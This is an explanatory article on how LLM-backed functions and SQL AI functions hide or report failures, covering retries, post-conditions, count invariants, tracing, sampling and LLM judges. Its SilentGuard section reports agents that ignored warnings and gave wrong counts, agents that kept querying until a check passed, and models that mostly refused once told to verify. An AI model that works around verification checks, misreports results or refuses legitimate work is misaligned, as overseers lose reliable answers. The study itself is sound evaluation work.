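At the support desk, the provider's service can time out, a database fault can leave a ticket blank, or the model can label the kettle ticket "delivery". The table shows what the calling code receives under each design in these three cases.

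| Design | Timeout | Blank ticket | Wrong label on the kettle ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default value (the original wrapper) | "other" | A category | "delivery" |
| Result type | A failure with its cause | A category | "delivery" |
| Error raised by default | An error | A category | "delivery" |
| Ceiling on failed calls | An error, if too many calls fail | A category | "delivery" |
| "Unclear" as a sixth answer | No change | Probably "unclear" | "delivery" or "unclear" |
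| Category with probabilities | No change | Probabilities, perhaps spread out | "delivery", perhaps with a low probability |
| Checks on input and output | No change | An error, if a check covers it | A retry, if a check covers it |

"No change" means a timeout still produces "other", because the last three designs deal only with the ticket and the model's answer. A developer would combine them with one of the designs for failed calls.

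### Returning a failure or raising it

A result type makes failure one of the things a function can return:

```python
@dataclass
class Answered:
    category: Category

@dataclass
class Failed:
    call_id: str
    cause: str

def classify(ticket: str) -> Answered | Failed: ...

match classify(ticket):
    case Answered(category):
        send_to_queue(ticket, category)
    case Failed(call_id, cause):
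        send_to_person(ticket, call_id, cause)
```

The calling code must check whether there is a category before it can use it. If a developer writes `send_to_queue(ticket, classify(ticket))`, a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched types before the code runs) will report that a `Failed` could be passed where a category is expected. Compilers for languages such as Rust and OCaml make this kind of check automatically, but in Python it is optional. `Failed` also records which call failed and why, which a developer needs to know in order to act.

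The drawback is a second branch everywhere the program calls `classify`. A hurried developer can fill that branch with `category = "other"`, which brings back the original problem, though anyone reading the code can now see it.

The other option is to return a plain category and raise an error if there isn't one. The calling line stays `category = classify(ticket)`, and if a developer forgets to handle failures, the program halts instead of returning a false label. But one bad ticket can then stop a job of forty thousand tickets, which tempts people to catch every error and continue.

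In the data platform Databricks, a failed row stops the query by default, according to the documentation page *ai_query function*. If the analyst sets `failOnError` to false, the function returns a structure with two fields, `response` and `errorMessage`. An analyst who lets the query continue therefore still gets the error messages, whereas BigQuery's AI.IF and Snowflake's functions return only NULL by default. The setting covers only errors from the model's endpoint, so other errors still stop the query.

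SQL can't force anyone to read the second field, though. An analyst who selects only `response` is back to a column with unexplained gaps.

### A ceiling on the share of failed calls

A ceiling allows a few failures but not many:

```python
categories = classify_all(tickets, max_error_ratio=0.05)
```

AI.IF's optional error limit catches faults that affect many calls at once, such as an outage, an exhausted quota or an invalid key. It doesn't count wrong values, because the calls that returned them succeeded.

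A ceiling also limits only the total number of failures. In a table of 10,000 reviews, a 5% ceiling permits 500 failures. If all of them were among the 1,000 negative reviews, the analyst would lose half of the group the query was meant to find, and the query would still finish normally. In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of the rows, a ceiling *c* allows up to *c*/*p* of that group to be lost.

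The right ceiling depends on the size of the table. Suppose 1% of calls normally fail at random. In 10,000 calls, there will usually be between about 80 and 120 failures, so a ceiling of 1.5% would almost never stop a healthy job. In 100 calls, two failures exceed that ceiling, and two or more occur by chance about 26% of the time.

Google Cloud charges for each call to the model, so a company whose query exceeds the ceiling may pay for thousands of good answers that it doesn't receive.

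### An answer that means "cannot tell"

The five categories give the model no way to report that a ticket is blank. A sixth one does:

```python
Category = Literal["billing", "delivery", "returns",
                   "account", "other", "unclear"]
```

The description should include when to choose "unclear", for example when the message is missing or fits two categories equally well. The wrapper shouldn't also return "unclear" for timeouts, or the desk would again have no way to tell a failed call from a real answer.

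Models don't always use such an option. In Li's tests with restaurant orders, the models could ask for clarification, but with the schema enforced, the four models together still accepted 51.7% of the orders for dishes that weren't on the menu. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, handled all of its off-menu orders correctly, so Li's results suggest the option becomes more useful as models improve.

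Even a strong model can return "unclear" only for problems it can detect in the text it receives. If a gateway cuts the mention of a double charge from a long ticket, the model receives a clear complaint about a late kettle.

Someone also has to read the unclear tickets. If nobody does, "unclear" becomes another neglected queue.

### A value that carries its uncertainty

A return value of "billing" doesn't show whether the model strongly favored that label or nearly picked "delivery". Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley described the general problem in `Uncertain<T>` (2014), a paper about a data type for estimates such as GPS positions. Ordinary types encourage developers to treat an estimate as a fact, and errors then grow as the program calculates with it. For instance, a walking speed calculated from two slightly wrong positions can be far off.

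The `Uncertain<T>` type stores a probability distribution instead of a single value, and calculations carry the distribution along. By default, a condition such as "speed is above 4" evaluates to true if it is more likely than not, and the developer can require a higher probability.

For the kettle ticket, this might look as follows:

```python
answer = classify(ticket)   # billing 0.70, delivery 0.25, other 0.05

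if answer.probability("billing") >= 0.9:
    send_to_queue(ticket, "billing")
else:
    send_to_person(ticket)
```

Developers can set the threshold by comparing the time it takes to sort a ticket by hand with the time it takes to correct a wrong label. Suppose sorting takes a person one minute and correcting takes ten. If the most likely category has probability *p*, relying on it leads to an average of 10(1 − *p*) minutes of correction. That is less than a minute only if *p* is above 0.9, so the kettle ticket should go to a person.

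Some APIs return token probabilities, which a wrapper could use to fill in these numbers. It could also call the model repeatedly and count the answers. But 20 calls would estimate a probability of 0.70 with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and would cost 20 times as much as one call.

A bigger difficulty is that the probability of a model writing "billing" can differ from the probability that "billing" is correct. In the earlier constrained-decoding example, the software gave the label "returns" with a probability of 71%, although the model would much more likely have written "delivery" without the constraint. To check the stated probabilities, the desk needs tickets with known correct labels. About nine in ten of the answers with a stated probability near 0.9 should be correct. The desk has to repeat this check whenever the model or the prompt changes.

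### How Strands AI Functions checks an answer

A post-condition is a check that a returned value must pass before the caller receives it. Strands AI Functions, a Python library that AWS launched in 2026 as an experiment, is built around such checks. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Labs* presents it as a way to narrow the "trust gap" by having developers concentrate on how to validate results. The ticket function could look like this:

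```python
def check_double_charge(answer: Category, ticket: str):
    if "charged me twice" in ticket.lower():
        assert answer == "billing", "Double charges go to billing."

@ai_function(post_conditions=[check_double_charge], max_attempts=3)
def classify(ticket: str) -> Category:
    assert ticket.strip(), "The ticket is empty."
    return f"Choose the support category for this message: {ticket}"
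```

The steps below follow the documentation, Strands Agents' *AI Functions*:

1. The program calls `classify(ticket)`, and the library runs the body of the function. If the ticket is blank, the first line raises an error before any model call. Otherwise the body returns the description that serves as the prompt.
2. The library sends the prompt to a model and requires an answer of the declared return type. Suppose the model answers "delivery".
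3. All the post-conditions run on the answer at the same time. Here, the only one fails.
4. The library sends the error message, "Double charges go to billing", back to the model. If several checks fail, the model gets all the messages together and can deal with them in one go.
5. The model tries again and answers "billing". The checks run again, and the library repeats this loop for up to three attempts.
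6. Once every check has passed, the function returns "billing".

This is one of the few designs that can catch a wrong value, but only if a rule covers it. The rule above misses a customer who writes "you took the money two times". Developers use a model because they can't write rules for every ticket.

Post-conditions suit tasks whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check. In *The Python Function That Implements Itself*, Willis, who writes for AWS, gives the example of a receipt parser. Receipt layouts vary widely, but quantity times price must equal the amount on each line, the lines must add up to the subtotal, and subtotal plus tax must equal the total.

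Such a check can show that an answer is consistent but not that it is accurate. Willis notes that if a model reads $8,400 as $840, the sums may still work out, and suggests also checking that the total appears in the receipt's text. This would catch a model's misreading, but not a zero the scanning software had dropped, because the check would compare the answer with the same damaged text.

Each retry is another model call, so three attempts can take three times as long and cost three times as much. A reader who reported using the pattern in production said that 60 to 85% of first attempts pass on messy documents. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of passing, a function limited to three attempts makes 1.56 calls on average and still fails on 6.4% of documents.

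### What the caller learns about failed attempts

After the kettle ticket's second attempt, the caller receives "billing", with no sign that the model's first answer was "delivery". This matters little for a single ticket, but if half of all tickets need a second attempt, the prompt is probably faulty. Willis advises developers to monitor how often their checks fail and to fix the prompt instead of adding retries. In *Software 3.1?*, another AWS article, Chambers also warns of retry loops "hidden" in projects.

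Strands promises in the library's package description that the function returns only when all checks pass, so running out of attempts presumably ends in an error. A developer can also call `classify.trace(ticket)` to get an object containing the value and a record of what contributed to it. That record is mainly meant for improving prompts.

Strands Agents' *GoalLoop* describes another tool from the same project, which repeats an agent's work until it meets a goal. It keeps a fuller history, recording every attempt with the feedback it received, whether the final one passed, and why the loop stopped. This record is separate from the agent's answer. If the loop reaches its limit, it simply ends, and a developer who doesn't ask for the record may use an answer that never passed.

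SymbolicAI, a library by ExtensityAI, leaves even more to the developer. According to ExtensityAI's *Contracts*, the developer's main function runs even if every attempt has failed, and it has to read a flag called `contract_successful` to detect this. An optional "graceful" mode suppresses the errors and skips the final type check. In one documented example, the function handles a failure by returning "Error: Processing failed due to contract violation." in the result field and marking it invalid in a second field. A program that reads only the first field would treat the error message as an answer, as Wu's assistant did.

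When its retries run out, a software kit for OCaml raises an error that contains a message, the reason for stopping and a list of the errors. A successful call could similarly return its number of attempts alongside the category.

### When the check is itself a model

Some requirements are hard to express in code, such as whether a summary gives enough context. Strands therefore lets a developer use one model function to check another, and GoalLoop automatically uses a model as the judge if the goal is written as a sentence. By default, the judge runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

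A judge given the same shortened ticket as the first model will probably approve "delivery" too, though Chambers calls the judge's verdict a second, independent evaluation.

Retries can make matters worse on difficult tickets. Let *e* be the share of attempts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *a* the share of right answers it rejects. If attempts are independent, the share of returned answers that are wrong is:

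*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose the judge rejects half of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. On ordinary tickets, where 5% of attempts are wrong, the loop cuts the error rate to 2.6%. On a ticket that the model gets wrong 90% of the time, 82% of the answers that pass the check and are returned are still wrong.

A judge would help more if it had better information than the first model. Chambers describes a check that runs a program's test suite and sends the failures back to the model. Citing the library's documentation, Chambers reports that agents pass roughly 10 to 15% more tests with this check than with the instruction alone. The figure comes from the project itself, but better information plausibly explains the gain, since a failed test gives the model evidence it didn't have before.

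### Counts that must add up

Some checks need neither a judge nor a correct answer to compare with. An invariant is a property that must hold whenever a system works properly. For a yes-or-no filter, the rows that match a condition *C* and the rows that match its negation must together equal all the rows:

*N*(*C*) + *N*(not *C*) = *N*(all)

Checking that the counts add up to the total would have exposed the 800 missing reviews, because 920 and 8,280 make 9,200, not 10,000. The analyst wouldn't have known which reviews had failed or why, but would have known not to publish the figure.

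Running the filter twice doubles the number of model calls. It is cheaper to ask for each verdict once and count the results:

```sql
SELECT verdict, COUNT(*)
FROM (SELECT AI.IF(('This review is negative: ', review)) AS verdict
      FROM reviews)
GROUP BY verdict;
```

This query returns three rows: 920 for TRUE, 8,280 for FALSE and 800 for NULL. The counts add up to 10,000, and the failures now appear in their own row.

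Checking that the counts add up to the number of inputs doesn't detect wrong verdicts. If the model judges 50 negative reviews to be positive, they move from the negative count to the positive count and the total stays the same. The check also misses failed calls that return a default value. If `classify` returns "other" after a timeout, the category counts add up to the number of tickets however many calls fail.

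### What SilentGuard found

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested what agents do when a count fails this check. In each of the 36 tasks in their main benchmark, an agent has to find out how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions by querying a service that returns only a number. They built six kinds of fault into the service, such as ignoring the last condition or reporting at most five matches. Every faulty reply had a status code of 200, and repeating the query gave the same wrong number.

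The SilentGuard harness tests each condition in a count query in turn by sending extra queries to the service. Suppose 300 records passed quality control and 90 of those are tumour samples. If the service ignores the tumour condition, it returns 300 for each of "passed and tumour", "passed and not tumour", and "passed". The first two counts should add up to the third, and they don't, so the harness repeats the call once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the reply before the agent reads it. The harness also rejects any final answer that relies on an unverified count, and after two rejections it answers that the count cannot be determined.

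The table gives averages for seven openly available models.

| What happened to a count that failed the check | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, so no check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
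| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

The agents generally noticed the warning but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on tasks without faults to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the agents to abstain helped a lot, but only when they also had the evidence from the check. A general instruction to be cautious left 73.3% of answers wrong.

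Dip and colleagues also separated the effect of evidence from that of enforcement, using another model as a judge:

| Wrong answers with a judge | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks what the judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the check's results | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the check's results | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking achieved almost nothing when the judge saw only the agent's work, because a wrong count looks like a correct one. When the judge also saw the check's results, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but also 13.9% of those without one. This supports the view that a model used as a post-condition needs information from outside the answer.

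Three more capable models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, made the same mistake. Without a guard, they gave wrong answers in 59 to 89% of the faulty runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst. A warning cut Sol's rate to 11.3%, but the other two stayed above 50%. When the researchers told the three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. With SilentGuard, none of the three had a wrong-answer rate above 1.4%. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

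SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by making the agent decline to answer. When calls were faulty, 95.8% of the agent's answers were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of calls are faulty, an agent with SilentGuard answers 67% of tasks and gets 3.3% of those wrong, while an agent without it answers 90% and gets 24.6% of those wrong.

The check also misses faults that keep the identity true. If a service that should count "tumor" also counts "tumor-adjacent", the opposite query leaves out both, and the two counts still add up to the total. After finishing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults that the check couldn't detect. The check can also raise false alarms when the data changes between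 queries or when fields have missing values, which require the three-way count above.

Repairing the answer was riskier than withholding it. On the new faults, a version that recounted using another method gave 79 correct answers instead of 41, but it also gave 102 wrong answers instead of 53. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

The faults in this benchmark are artificial, and SilentGuard's check suits the six main kinds. To see whether such faults occur in practice, the researchers sent slightly misnamed filters to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When agents used nine of these databases with slightly wrong documentation, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Almost all of that reduction came from a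 simpler check that rejects parameter names the database doesn't publish. That check did just as well on its own.

### Would developers ignore the warning too?

The 70.1% comes from tests of language models, so it doesn't estimate how many developers would disregard a warning. Dip and colleagues cite research suggesting that models guess because training and scoring reward guessing. The risk of an embarrassing wrong figure in a report may discourage a developer from guessing, though a deadline an hour away may encourage it. Developers can also ask a colleague, read the documentation or come back to the problem tomorrow, whereas these agents had at most 16 turns.

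The result for withholding probably carries over better, because it depends less on anyone's judgement. A program can't send a ticket to the wrong queue if it never receives a category, whether a person or an agent wrote the program.

Unlike the agents, developers can change the harness, so one who is tired of blocked tickets can catch the error and return "other". Some agents found a milder workaround in a version of the experiment where the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible. They kept sending different queries until one passed. Across the seven models, between 0.5% and 24.8% of answers in that version were wrong. People may also work around a block they find too inconvenient, so it helps to give them something useful to do with a blocked ticket, such as sending it to a colleague with the reason attached.

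### Letting long jobs finish

Stopping at the first failure can be very expensive. If each call fails with probability *f* and every failure forces the job to start again, a job of *n* calls needs on average this many calls to finish:

[(1 − *f*)⁻ⁿ − 1] / *f*

If any failed call makes a job start over, processing 10,000 reviews takes an average of about 17,200 calls when one call in 10,000 fails at random, and about 22 million when one in 1,000 does. Databricks' *Use ai_query* recommends setting `failOnError` to false for large workloads, so that analysts can keep the successful results without processing everything again.

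A job can finish without hiding its failures if it treats running the calls and using the answers as separate steps. The first step saves an answer or an error for every ticket:

```sql
CREATE TABLE sorted AS
SELECT id, ai_query('our-model',
                    'Choose the support category: ' || message,
                    failOnError => false) AS answer
FROM tickets;

SELECT COUNT(*) AS tickets, COUNT(answer.errorMessage) AS failed
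FROM sorted;
```

The second query counts the failures, because COUNT skips empty fields. The job can then retry only the failed tickets, and stop before sending anything to a queue if too many have failed. The company still has all the answers it paid for if the job stops. Any errors left after the retries are tied to specific tickets, which a person can read.

Snowflake's functions allow the same arrangement if the analyst asks for error details. It mainly requires some storage and an extra step that someone has to write. A platform could avoid both by printing "800 of 10,000 rows failed" above the results by default. The query would still finish, and the analyst would learn of the failures without having to suspect them first.

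Functions that condense many rows into one answer need a different solution, because the result has no separate place for each row's error. When Snowflake changed most of its functions to return NULL, it left out the two that summarise or analyse groups of rows, and said it was still considering how they should treat rows that cause errors. If a summary of customer complaints leaves out 800 of 10,000 reviews, the text reads just as smoothly. The function could also return the number of reviews it used, so that readers would know the summary covers only 9,200.

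## Do logs, tests and sampled reading keep developers informed?

A line showing that a summary covers 9,200 of 10,000 reviews helps only if someone reads it. Once a developer has set up recording, software does it automatically, but someone has to spend time every week reading the records. For example, one message in the log of Wu's assistant went unread for five days.

### What a trace of a model call holds

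OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, so that different tools can read the same records. Its conventions for generative AI list what software should record about each model call. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record for the kettle ticket might look like this:

| Information | Kettle ticket | Requirement |
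|---|---|---|
| Type of operation and provider | `chat`, `openai` | Required |
| Model requested and model that replied | Two names, usually the same | Expected if available |
| Temperature and length limit | 0 and 100 tokens | Recommended |
| Tokens in the prompt and in the reply | 58 and 3 | Recommended |
| Why the model stopped | `stop` | Recommended |
| Type of error | Left out, because the call succeeded | Required if the call fails |
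| Instructions, prompt and reply | Left out | Only if the developer opts in |

Even without the text, this record can reveal some failures. If the error is recorded before the wrapper discards it, a timeout appears as an error type even though the wrapper returns "other". A blank ticket shows up as an unusually short prompt. But the record looks much the same whether the model answered "billing" or "delivery".

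OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and replies by default because they are often large and may contain personal information. Storing them can be expensive or conflict with regulations, and a company may not want everyone who monitors its servers to read its customers' messages. For products in regular use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

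Developers have to turn recording on before anything goes wrong, as with BigQuery's logs and intercepted traffic. Even then, many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If the support desk keeps a random 1%, there is a 99% chance that the trace for the kettle ticket is gone. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests running the code that stores prompts and replies whether or not the system keeps the trace.

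### The scan that found nothing

*Loud Camel* is a tool that helps academics promote their research. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026), a blog post by one of its developers, describes a daily scan that scored a couple of dozen items for a user and found none relevant, which looked like the result of a quiet week.

The model had reached its length limit and stopped mid-reply. The parser tried to repair the broken JSON by collecting every name and value it could find, at any depth, into one flat object. The next part of the program searched this object for the items it had sent, found none of them, and gave each one a default score of zero. Every type check passed, and the costs looked normal. Two days later a second model call in the product failed in the same way, and a third did so the day after.

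An alert for scans that found no relevant items would have caught the failure, but it would also have gone off when nothing was wrong. If 10% of items are normally relevant, a scan of 24 items has an 8% chance of finding none (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). With a hundred users, that would be about eight false alarms a day.

The developer proposes a more precise warning. If the reply doesn't contain the items the program asked about, the program should log a line such as "scored 0 of N items, response shape unexpected". A quiet week wouldn't trigger this warning, because a proper reply contains a score for every item even if all the scores are low. The developer estimates that this line would have turned a four-day outage into a four-minute fix, assuming someone saw it immediately.

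A standard trace could also have revealed the cause. When a model reaches its length limit, the field that records why it stopped contains "length" instead of "stop", and software can log this field without storing any text. A reply that is supposed to be complete JSON should never end at the limit, so an alert on this field would raise few false alarms.

The developer also recommends testing the parser with replies that break off. The parser should return either nothing or the complete part, never a rearranged object. These tests take milliseconds and don't call a model.

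### Alarms that people stop reading

People who receive many false alarms tend to start ignoring real ones, a problem engineers call alert fatigue. Suppose the support desk has ten charts, and software checks each one hourly with a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The desk then gets an average of 2.4 false alarms a day, or about 72 a month. If a real fault occurs once a month, about 99% of the alarms will be false, so someone who ignores them all will usually be right.

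Waiting for two alarms in a row on the same chart would add an hour's delay, but it would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a month if the hours are independent. They may not be, since a sale on kettles could push up the number of delivery tickets all day.

The desk can reserve immediate alarms for things that shouldn't happen in a working system, such as category counts that don't add up or a JSON reply that ends at the length limit. A rise in the share of "other" tickets is merely unusual and could go into a weekly report.

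The evidence on alarms comes mainly from other fields. The operators at Three Mile Island suddenly faced a large number of alarms, whereas a developer is more likely to get a small but steady number that rarely matter. Wu's unread message is closer to the developer's situation, but it is one case from a system run by one person.

### How many answers does someone have to read?

No alarm goes off when the model labels the kettle ticket "delivery", so someone has to read the ticket and the answer together. If a share *p* of answers is wrong and a person reads *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one wrong answer is among them is:

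1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. The table assumes ten seconds per answer.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers to read | Reading time | Average time between wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours | 3 hours |

By the same rule, someone who reads 300 answers and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 400 wrong labels in a table of 40,000 tickets.

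The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every wrong answer. Bainbridge described a half-hour limit on watching for rare events. That limit may not apply exactly here, because reading tickets is more varied than watching a dial, but someone looking for an error that turns up every three hours will plausibly start to skim.

If the reader catches only a share *r* of the errors, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

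1 − (1 − *rp*)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong and the reader catches 70% of the wrong ones (*r* = 70%), they must read 427 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. A reader who caught every error would need 299. The desk can estimate *r* by mixing in answers it knows are wrong and counting how many the reader finds. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Reading in several short sessions is probably better than reading in one long one.

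Reading even a small sample can expose a common failure. In the earlier example where timeouts became "other", about 68% of the tickets in that category were failed calls. A developer who read three random "other" tickets would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one failed call.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose 1% of the shop's customers write in Welsh, and the function gets 20% of their tickets wrong. A table of 40,000 tickets would then contain 80 wrong labels from this group. A random sample of 300 tickets contains only about three in Welsh and has a 55% chance of including none of the 80 errors. If the sample does include one, the reader will probably take it for an isolated mistake.

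A stratified sample avoids this by taking a set number of answers from each group. If the desk divides its tickets into ten groups and reads 30 from each, it still reads 300 tickets in total, but it will find six errors on average among the Welsh tickets, and the chance of finding none is about 0.1%.

The results need weighting afterwards. If *W* is a group's share of all tickets and *e* is the error rate found in that group, the overall rate is:

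overall error rate = Σ *W* × *e*, summed over the groups

If the function gets 2% of all other tickets wrong, pooling the 300 answers would give an error rate of 3.8%, because a tenth of the sample comes from 1% of the customers. Weighting each group by its share of customers gives about 2.2%.

Stratified sampling works only if the desk thinks of the right groups. Language, product and category are obvious choices, and a trace adds others, such as very long or very short prompts and calls that needed a retry. The desk could still miss a fault that affects customers with an apostrophe in their surname, so some of the sample should remain random.

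### Separate figures for format and correctness

Error rates can also differ greatly between tasks. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of calling the same model from Python on five business tasks. They checked whether each reply fitted the schema, then had a program compare the reply's content with the expected result and flag any score below 0.99 out of 1.

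| Task | Replies that fitted the schema | Flagged for their content | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting data from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Deciding how to handle a support request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

The flagged replies may not all be errors, since a single mismatched field could trigger a flag and nobody had reviewed them. The percentages are also a poor guide to current error rates, because the 3,691 replies came from only 300 distinct inputs, all artificial, and the model, gpt-4o-mini, is long out of date. But every reply had passed the schema check, so a chart of valid replies would have shown the policy answers and the summaries as equally successful.

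Across all five tasks combined, the flagged share is 35%, which doesn't describe any of them well. Shapiro and colleagues recommend evaluating riskier tasks more thoroughly instead of relying on one figure for every task. They also advise teams to log separately what the provider returned, what the schema accepted, and the result of the check or review.

A rise in valid replies can hide a rise in wrong answers that reach the rest of the program. This happened when Li enforced a schema on Llama-3.1-8B's restaurant orders.

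A trace can hold both kinds of result. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for an evaluation's name, score and explanation, but someone still has to run the evaluation to fill them in.

### What a test set leaves out

The support desk could label 500 tickets once as a test set and run `classify` on them after every change to the model, the prompt or the wrapper. This takes much less work than reading new answers each time, and a drop in the score is easier to interpret because the tickets stay the same.

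The staff who choose the tickets will probably leave out the blank ones, because there is nothing to label. They can't include questions about a product that the shop hasn't launched yet. If a share *u* of today's tickets is of a kind the test set lacks, the function's real accuracy is:

(1 − *u*) × accuracy on familiar tickets + *u* × accuracy on new ones

Suppose the function scores 97% on the test set, but 10% of today's tickets are about a new subscription service, and it gets only half of those right. Its accuracy on today's tickets is then 92.3%, while the test score is still 97%. The desk would need to keep adding labelled tickets from its samples to the test set to narrow that gap.

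The labels can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes graders that gave low scores to correct answers because the reference answers didn't include them. If the desk's rules allow either of two queues for some tickets but the test set lists only one, the function will lose points when it picks the other.

### When a model does the reading

Many teams use a model as a judge because it can check all 40,000 answers overnight. The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's, but a judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss every error. If 95% of the function's answers are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with the staff 95% of the time.

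Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the judge that approves everything, both *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are 0.95, so kappa is 0. A perfect judge would have a kappa of 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. Raw agreement was 33 to 42 points higher than kappa for every judge, probably in part because it leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

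Judges varied far more on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label 96% of the time and GPT-4o only 67%. A judge's rank on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The support desk would therefore need to use its own tickets to test a judge.

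Running the judge twice isn't a good test, because both runs can have the same bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly consistent verdicts from one run to the next, but it favoured one of the two answer positions, choosing it in about 62% of comparisons instead of 50%.

A judge may also share the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. The researchers then used some of the models to grade the others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it chose the same answer itself, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company.

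Using a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but two of these judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, that means both are wrong on nearly 5% of the reply pairs instead of about 0.6%.

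Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The main group of ten judges consisted of five smaller open models with two prompts each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three stronger models had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding weaker models made a group's errors more varied but didn't necessarily improve its decisions. By majority vote, a mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models alone were right 93.3% of the time. When only one of the three was wrong, the other two outvoted it, so a second and third judge still had some value.

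Using another kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built specifically to make such decisions and found that their errors also correlated with those of general language models.

Model judges can do well when the instructions are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judged whether replies broke particular rules. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the model and people, and 0.76 between one person and another. The test used only 90 replies, but it suggests that a written rule such as "double charges go to billing" would help a judge as much as it helps the function.

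The result also depends on who provides the human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the crowdworkers. A billing specialist and a temporary worker might likewise disagree about the kettle ticket.

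### Correcting a judge's figures

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation software either treats a judge's verdicts as the truth or applies rough corrections. The desk can do better if it knows what share of wrong answers the judge rejects (*d*) and what share of right answers it rejects (*a*). If the judge rejects a share *m* of all answers, the function's actual error rate is:

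*e* = (*m* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

The judge in the earlier retry example rejects half of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. If the function is wrong on 5% of tickets, the judge rejects 4.4% of its answers. This rejection rate is close to the error rate, but 43% of the rejected answers are correct, and the judge accepts half of the wrong ones. If a faulty update doubles the error rate to 10%, the rejection rate rises only to 6.8%.

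To estimate *d* and *a*, staff have to label a sample that includes answers the judge approved. Reading only the rejected answers would save time, but it wouldn't reveal the errors the judge missed. Staff also need to update the estimates, because a judge that handles ordinary tickets well may make the same mistakes as the function on tickets about a new subscription service.

### A legal duty to keep logs

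The EU AI Act will soon require some companies to keep records of how their AI systems behave. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system. Sorting kettle tickets probably doesn't count as high-risk, but a wrapped function that screens job applicants might well count, since the law covers many uses in employment.

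The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

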